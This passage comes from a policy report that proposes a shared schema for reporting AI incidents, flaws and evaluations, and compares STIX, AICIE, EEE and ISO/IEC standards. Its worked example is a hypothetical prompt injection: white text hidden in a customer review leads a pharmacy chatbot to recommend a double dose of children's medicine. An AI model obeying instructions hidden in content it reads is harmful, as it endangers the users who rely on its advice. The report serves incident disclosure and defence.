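McGregor divides AI incidents into attacks on AI systems, deliberate misuse and accidents, and advises people to specify which they mean. NIST's *AI Incident Management* describes a planned project on cybersecurity attacks and another on misuse and malfunction. But McGregor points out that misuse becomes a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request, so a field that allows only one category would often force a guess.

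The record type should distinguish only between evaluations, flaws and incidents. Separate fields can record whether harm occurred and whether anyone intended it. A near miss is an incident with "no" in the harm field. Software can convert that record to fit either the OECD's definition or the ISO/IEC draft's.

#### Source and confidence

A reader needs to know who sent a record, how the sender is connected to the system, and whether the sender saw the event, ran the test or copied the information from elsewhere. The sender's name should be optional, because AICIE requires a postal address and so rules out direct anonymous reports. Any statement about the cause needs a status such as "suspected", so that readers don't mistake the pharmacy's "we think" for an established fact.

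#### Required fields and missing values

Every required field excludes some records, so the core below has only nine required fields. Software can fill in three of them, and a person fills in the other six, plus one more for an incident or an evaluation.

A required field should contain either a value or the reason it is missing ("withheld" or "unknown"). In EEE's database, 81% of results leave out the platform that ran the model, and another 18% mark it as unknown. Readers can't tell how many of the 81% left it out deliberately.

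Marking a field "withheld" can reveal sensitive information. If a report marks the steps to reproduce a flaw this way, an attacker learns that working steps exist. Senders should therefore be free to leave out optional fields without comment.

#### Markings

STIX can mark a whole record or a single field, and the schema should allow both. But some software discards field markings, so the sender shouldn't rely on recipients to obey them. It is safer to send each class of recipient, or disclosure tier, a separate version with the sensitive fields removed. The sender's software can use the field markings to produce these versions.

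Some fields need to be made less precise instead of removed. For times, the draft incident extensions from OASIS include a separate field that gives the precision. A sender could then report "March 2026" without implying that the event happened on 1 March.

#### Evidence

A record should point to transcripts and logs but not contain them. The pointer should include the holder's name, a hash, a contact and the date until which the holder will keep the files. ETSI requires every AICIE report to give the location of supporting material, preferably as a web link. A link suits a public news story better than private material such as a mother's conversation about her son.

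#### Corrections

EEE's plan to add a note to a faulty record works inside one database, but the note won't reach copies people have already downloaded. A revised STIX record keeps its identifier and gets a new modification time, so a recipient's software can replace its old copy when the new one arrives.

The schema should follow STIX, with a revision number on each record that increases whenever the record is revised. A retraction would be a final revision that briefly states why the record was withdrawn. Only the original sender could revise a record, but anyone could publish a separate record disputing it.

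#### Links and extensions

Neither EEE nor AICIE has a field that connects a test result with a later incident. Such a field should give the other record's identifier, the type of connection and the sender's confidence in it.

Extensions would hold fields that only some users need, such as a country's legal categories or the messages between agents. They should never change the meaning of a core field, because a recipient may ignore them.

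### The core fields

| Field | Purpose | Required? | Sensitivity | OECD/AICIE | EEE | STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Identify the rules the record follows | Yes | None | Version (AICIE only) | `schema_version` | `spec_version` |
| `id` | Identify the record | Yes | Low if random | None | `evaluation_id` | `id` |
| `revision` | Show which copy is newest | Yes | None | None | None | `modified` |
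| `record_type` | Separate evaluations, flaws and incidents | Yes | Low | Severity, in part | None | `type` |
| `date` | Date the event or test | Yes | Medium | Date of first occurrence | `evaluation_timestamp` | Only in draft extensions |
| `system` | Name the model and application, with versions | Yes | Medium | System name and version | `model_info` | Software object |
| `source` | Show who is reporting and how they know | Yes | High if named | Submitter | `source_metadata` | `created_by_ref`, `confidence` |
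| `summary` | Describe the matter briefly | Yes | High | Title, description | `evaluation_description` | `name`, `description` |
| `sharing` | State who may receive the record or field | Yes | None | None | None | Marking references |
| `harm` | State whether harm occurred, its type and extent | For incidents | Medium | Severity, type and amount of harm | None | Only in draft extensions |
| `result` | Give a score or threshold, with uncertainty | For evaluations | Medium to high | None | `metric_config`, `score_details` | None |
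| `cause` | Give the cause, any intent and the confidence | No | High before repair | Relation to the AI system | None | Linked attack pattern or vulnerability |
| `actions` | Describe a repair or precaution | No | Low | Action taken | None | Course of action |
| `evidence` | Point to logs and transcripts | No | Medium | Supporting material | `detailed_evaluation_results` | `external_references` |
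| `links` | Connect related records | No | Medium to high | None | None | Relationship objects |
| `not_given` | Explain missing values | If a required value is missing | Low to medium | None | None | None |
| `extensions` | Hold specialised fields | No | Varies | Additional information | `additional_details` | `extensions` |

AICIE requires the severity and type of harm, which a reporter may not know on the first day, but it does not require the date or the system.

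### A flaw found in a test and again in an incident

Suppose that Example AI, which develops the pharmacy's model, Chat 3, tested the model before release in November 2025. It showed the model 400 web pages with hidden instructions, and the model followed them 36 times. Example AI released the model in January and advised customers to remove invisible text. In March the planted review led the pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a double dose. When Example AI read the pharmacy's report, it recognised the flaw and told the pharmacy about the test. The pharmacy then issued a second revision of its report with a link to the test.

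These are the public versions of the two records. The listings leave out the schema version and shorten the identifiers.

```json
[
  { "id": "7c41", "revision": 1, "record_type": "evaluation",
    "sharing": "public", "date": "2025",
    "source": { "role": "developer", "basis": "own_test" },
    "summary": "A model sometimes obeyed instructions hidden in web pages.",
    "result": { "outcome": "flaw_found" },
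    "not_given": { "system": "withheld" } },
  { "id": "e93a", "revision": 2, "record_type": "incident",
    "sharing": "public", "date": "2026-Q1",
    "source": { "role": "operator", "basis": "own_records" },
    "summary": "A shop's chatbot followed text hidden in a review and gave dangerous medical advice.",
    "harm": { "occurred": "yes", "type": "physical", "people": 1 },
    "not_given": { "system": "withheld", "links": "withheld" } }
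]
```

A sharing group of pharmacies and AI developers would receive these:

```json
[
  { "id": "7c41", "revision": 1, "record_type": "evaluation",
    "sharing": "group", "date": "2025-11",
    "system": { "model": "chat-3", "model_version": "rc2" },
    "source": { "role": "developer", "basis": "own_test", "name": "Example AI" },
    "summary": "Chat 3 sometimes obeyed instructions hidden in web pages.",
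    "result": { "failures": 36, "attempts": 400 } },
  { "id": "e93a", "revision": 2, "record_type": "incident",
    "sharing": "group", "date": "2026-03",
    "system": { "model": "chat-3", "model_version": "2026-01", "plugin": "reviews 2.3" },
    "source": { "role": "operator", "basis": "own_records" },
    "summary": "White text in a customer review made a chatbot recommend a double dose.",
    "harm": { "occurred": "yes", "type": "physical", "people": 1 },
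    "cause": { "type": "hidden_instruction", "status": "suspected" },
    "actions": "Install version 2.4 of the review plug-in.",
    "links": [ { "type": "same_flaw", "id": "7c41", "status": "suspected" } ],
    "not_given": { "system.application": "withheld" } }
]
```

The regulator's versions add names, exact dates and pointers to the evidence:

```json
[
  { "id": "7c41", "revision": 1, "record_type": "evaluation",
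    "sharing": "regulator", "date": "2025-11-18",
    "system": { "model": "chat-3", "model_version": "rc2" },
    "source": { "role": "developer", "basis": "own_test", "name": "Example AI" },
    "summary": "Chat 3 sometimes obeyed hidden instructions. We released it on 12 January with advice to customers.",
    "result": { "failures": 36, "attempts": 400 },
    "evidence": { "holder": "Example AI", "sha256": "b81f07",
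      "contact": "safety@example-ai.example", "kept_until": "2027-11-18" } },
  { "id": "e93a", "revision": 2, "record_type": "incident",
    "sharing": "regulator", "date": "2026-03-03",
    "system": { "model": "chat-3", "model_version": "2026-01",
      "application": "CounterChat", "application_version": "4.1", "plugin": "reviews 2.3" },
    "source": { "role": "operator", "basis": "own_records", "name": "Example Pharmacies" },
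    "summary": "CounterChat recommended a double dose of children's paracetamol. A child spent a night in hospital.",
    "harm": { "occurred": "yes", "type": "physical", "people": 1 },
    "cause": { "type": "hidden_instruction", "status": "suspected" },
    "links": [ { "type": "same_flaw", "id": "7c41", "status": "suspected" } ],
    "evidence": { "holder": "Example Pharmacies", "sha256": "44d9e2",
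      "contact": "incidents@pharmacies.example", "kept_until": "2028-03-03" } }
]
```

| Reader | What the reader can conclude | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Hidden text led a shop's chatbot to harm somebody, and the incident has a link to some other record | The shop, the model, and the fact that its developer had found the flaw before release |
| Sharing group | Chat 3 has this weakness, its developer knew, and a newer plug-in may prevent the problem | The pharmacy's name, the exact date and the evidence |
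| Regulator | Which company knew what, when it knew, and who holds the logs | The family's name and the conversation, unless the regulator asks for them |

The link shows only that the two companies suspect the same flaw. The three readers can't conclude that the pharmacy's chatbot obeyed hidden text 9% of the time, because Example AI tested an earlier version of the model, without the pharmacy's plug-in and on different pages.

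The link is among the most sensitive fields. Even if the public incident record hid the model's name, readers could find it by following a link to a test record that named Chat 3. Software that prepares a public version therefore has to check every linked record.

Withholding the link also hides the fact most embarrassing to the developer, that it knew about the flaw. The schema lets the companies withhold the link as easily as the boy's hospital stay. A journalist who sees "withheld" beside the links can at least ask about them, but it would be better for the regulator, rather than the two companies, to decide whether that field stays secret.

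The group's version is more than a shortened copy of the regulator's, because it adds repair advice. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes continuing information exchange, meant for learning and prevention, from formal notification to an authority.

Using one identifier for all three versions lets a regulator find the public record easily. But if somebody leaks the group's version, the identifier connects the public record to Chat 3. A STIX converter would need separate identifiers anyway, because STIX distinguishes versions of an object by modification time, not by audience.

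### Reporting a threshold instead of a score

The government institute with 150 secret questions about biological weapons could report only whether the model crossed a threshold. Suppose it asked a panel of specialists the same questions, and they answered 60% correctly on average. The result field might then look like this:

```json
"result": {
  "measure": "share of questions answered correctly",
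  "threshold": "average score of a specialist panel",
  "threshold_set_on": "2026-02-10",
  "outcome": "crossed",
  "confidence": 0.95,
  "attempts": 150,
  "method": "Safeguards off; prompt chosen on separate practice questions"
}
```

The institute needs a margin for chance. For a model whose true rate is exactly 60%, the standard error on 150 questions is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04

A 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 8 percentage points on either side. The institute would report "crossed" for 102 or more correct answers, "not crossed" for 78 or fewer, and "unclear" for anything in between.

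If a record gives only a coarse result, the stated uncertainty has to be just as coarse, so the record shouldn't include an ordinary confidence interval. An interval of 62% to 76% on 150 questions would let a statistician work out that the model answered exactly 104 correctly.

The drawback is that readers can no longer compare models. A model with 102 correct answers would have the same public result as one with all 150, so readers couldn't tell if a developer's next model had improved from one score to the other. They also couldn't combine results from two institutes that used different questions or thresholds. A second threshold at 80% would restore some of the detail but also reveal more about the most dangerous models.

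The remaining information is enough for some decisions. A government that requires stronger security for any model that matches specialists needs to know whether a model reached that threshold, but not by how much. It also matters when the tester chose the threshold, because a tester who chose it after seeing the score could produce whichever outcome it wanted. Outsiders can check that date only if the tester gave the threshold to somebody else beforehand.

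Allied institutes could exchange the exact score in a group version. If they also run the same test, they lose no comparability among themselves.

### Whether a small core says too little

Critics could fairly object that a small core holds too little information and that people won't fill in a full one. The rules above would allow a record with an unknown system, an unknown date and the summary "The chatbot gave bad advice". The core also leaves out facts recipients want, such as which safeguards were running and whether the reporter has already gone public.

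Longer forms, by contrast, include fields that some reporters can't fill in. Agarwal and Nene propose 30 fields, including eight for types of harm. A telecoms operator with a legal duty to report might complete them all, but a volunteer who found traces of an unknown agent on a website could fill in only a few. EEE's database suggests that most contributors would leave the rest blank.

The objection is weaker if people don't have to complete the whole record at once. A harness can supply the settings of a test, and the pharmacy's software can add its own version number. The sender can provide other details in a later revision, much as banks do under FIRE. Recipients could also count their follow-up questions. If they ask about safeguards after most incidents, the core should include a field for them. The maintainers should remove any core field that nobody uses.

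Recipients will still sometimes get only a vague record. That is probably better than a longer form that the sender abandons, because the recipient can ask for more detail. If nobody has time to ask, this argument fails, and a small core would mainly produce many vague reports.

### Four routes to a standard

#### Extending STIX

STIX already has identifiers, revisions, markings and links, and TAXII can deliver the records. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) explains that MITRE based its AI incident records on a STIX 2.1 bundle to stay in line with existing cybersecurity standards. A sharing group could start with a private extension without asking permission and later propose adding it to the standard.

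The main objection to extending STIX is that recipients may ignore extensions, and nearly everything specific to AI would be in one. A health regulator without STIX software would gain little from the format's security features.

Adoption by OASIS could also split the extension into two versions. Under OASIS's draft policy, people outside the STIX committee can only send comments on the official copy. The original authors may keep developing their own copy, but under a different name. If the extension became part of STIX, its fields would move within each record, so old and new records would have different layouts. OASIS thinks it best to accept both layouts and have validators warn about the old one.

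#### Building on AICIE's directory

ETSI's directory requires almost no agreement, since each database can keep its own format. ETSI describes the aim as "connective tissue for sharing" among communities that will continue to use different standards. A common schema could also be listed in the directory, since "specification" is one of its resource types.

But two databases listed in the directory may still have incompatible records. The directory has no field for the specification a database follows, so a program couldn't pick out all the databases that use the common schema. The owner could name the specification in the field for additional details, but probably only people would notice it there. The directory is also at an early stage, and ETSI's sample listing still has "TBD" as the web address for ETSI's own collection of resources.

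#### Waiting for ISO/IEC 25870

Governments are most likely to ask for the same information if an international standard defines it. *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, a notice of the proposed standard from the British standards body BSI, calls the work urgent because AI use is growing rapidly. It says organisations need a cohesive framework to collect consistent data as regulations start to require incident reports. A company that operates in ten countries would benefit greatly if all ten accepted one set of fields.

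However, laws in New York and Illinois will start to require reports in January 2027, about nine months before the ISO/IEC standard's target date. If each state has designed its own form by the time the standard is published, officials may not want to switch.

Early users would also have to keep up with changes to the standard. The proposal was for a "common reporting framework", but Garris describes a narrower document covering only data elements. The standard is also for incidents, so evaluation results would still need their own format.

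#### Keeping separate formats and using converters

Converters let people keep the tools they know. EEE has converters for three harnesses, and its contributors have written 15 more for leaderboards and other sources of results. One format also seems unlikely to replace all the others. McGregor counts roughly 100 organisations that collect related records, including incident databases, sharing centres, child safety groups and companies that sell data on commercial risks.

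A converter between incident databases can't supply information that nobody collected. Agarwal and Nene compared two databases against the 26 public fields in their proposed schema and found only five in both, so a converter between them could translate little beyond the identifier, title, date, deployer and developer. Six fields were in neither database, including the application's version, the severity and the cause.

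Converting directly between n formats also takes n(n − 1) converters, one in each direction for every pair. If each format instead converts to and from a common format, the total falls to 2n. For ten formats, that is 20 converters instead of 90. So even people who want to keep separate formats have a reason to agree on a small core.

#### Combining the routes

The best first step is probably to build converters around a small core of shared fields, because nobody has to abandon an existing format and mistakes are easy to correct. Security teams could exchange the same fields as a STIX extension, and ETSI's directory could help others find the databases. The maintainers could align the incident fields with ISO/IEC 25870 when it is published, and the version number in each record would show which rules apply.

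Somebody would have to pay for this work for years. Every time a harness or database changes its format, its converter may fail or, worse, put values in the wrong fields without an error message. Volunteers can write the first version of a converter, but a regulator that depends on it needs someone whose job is to repair it.
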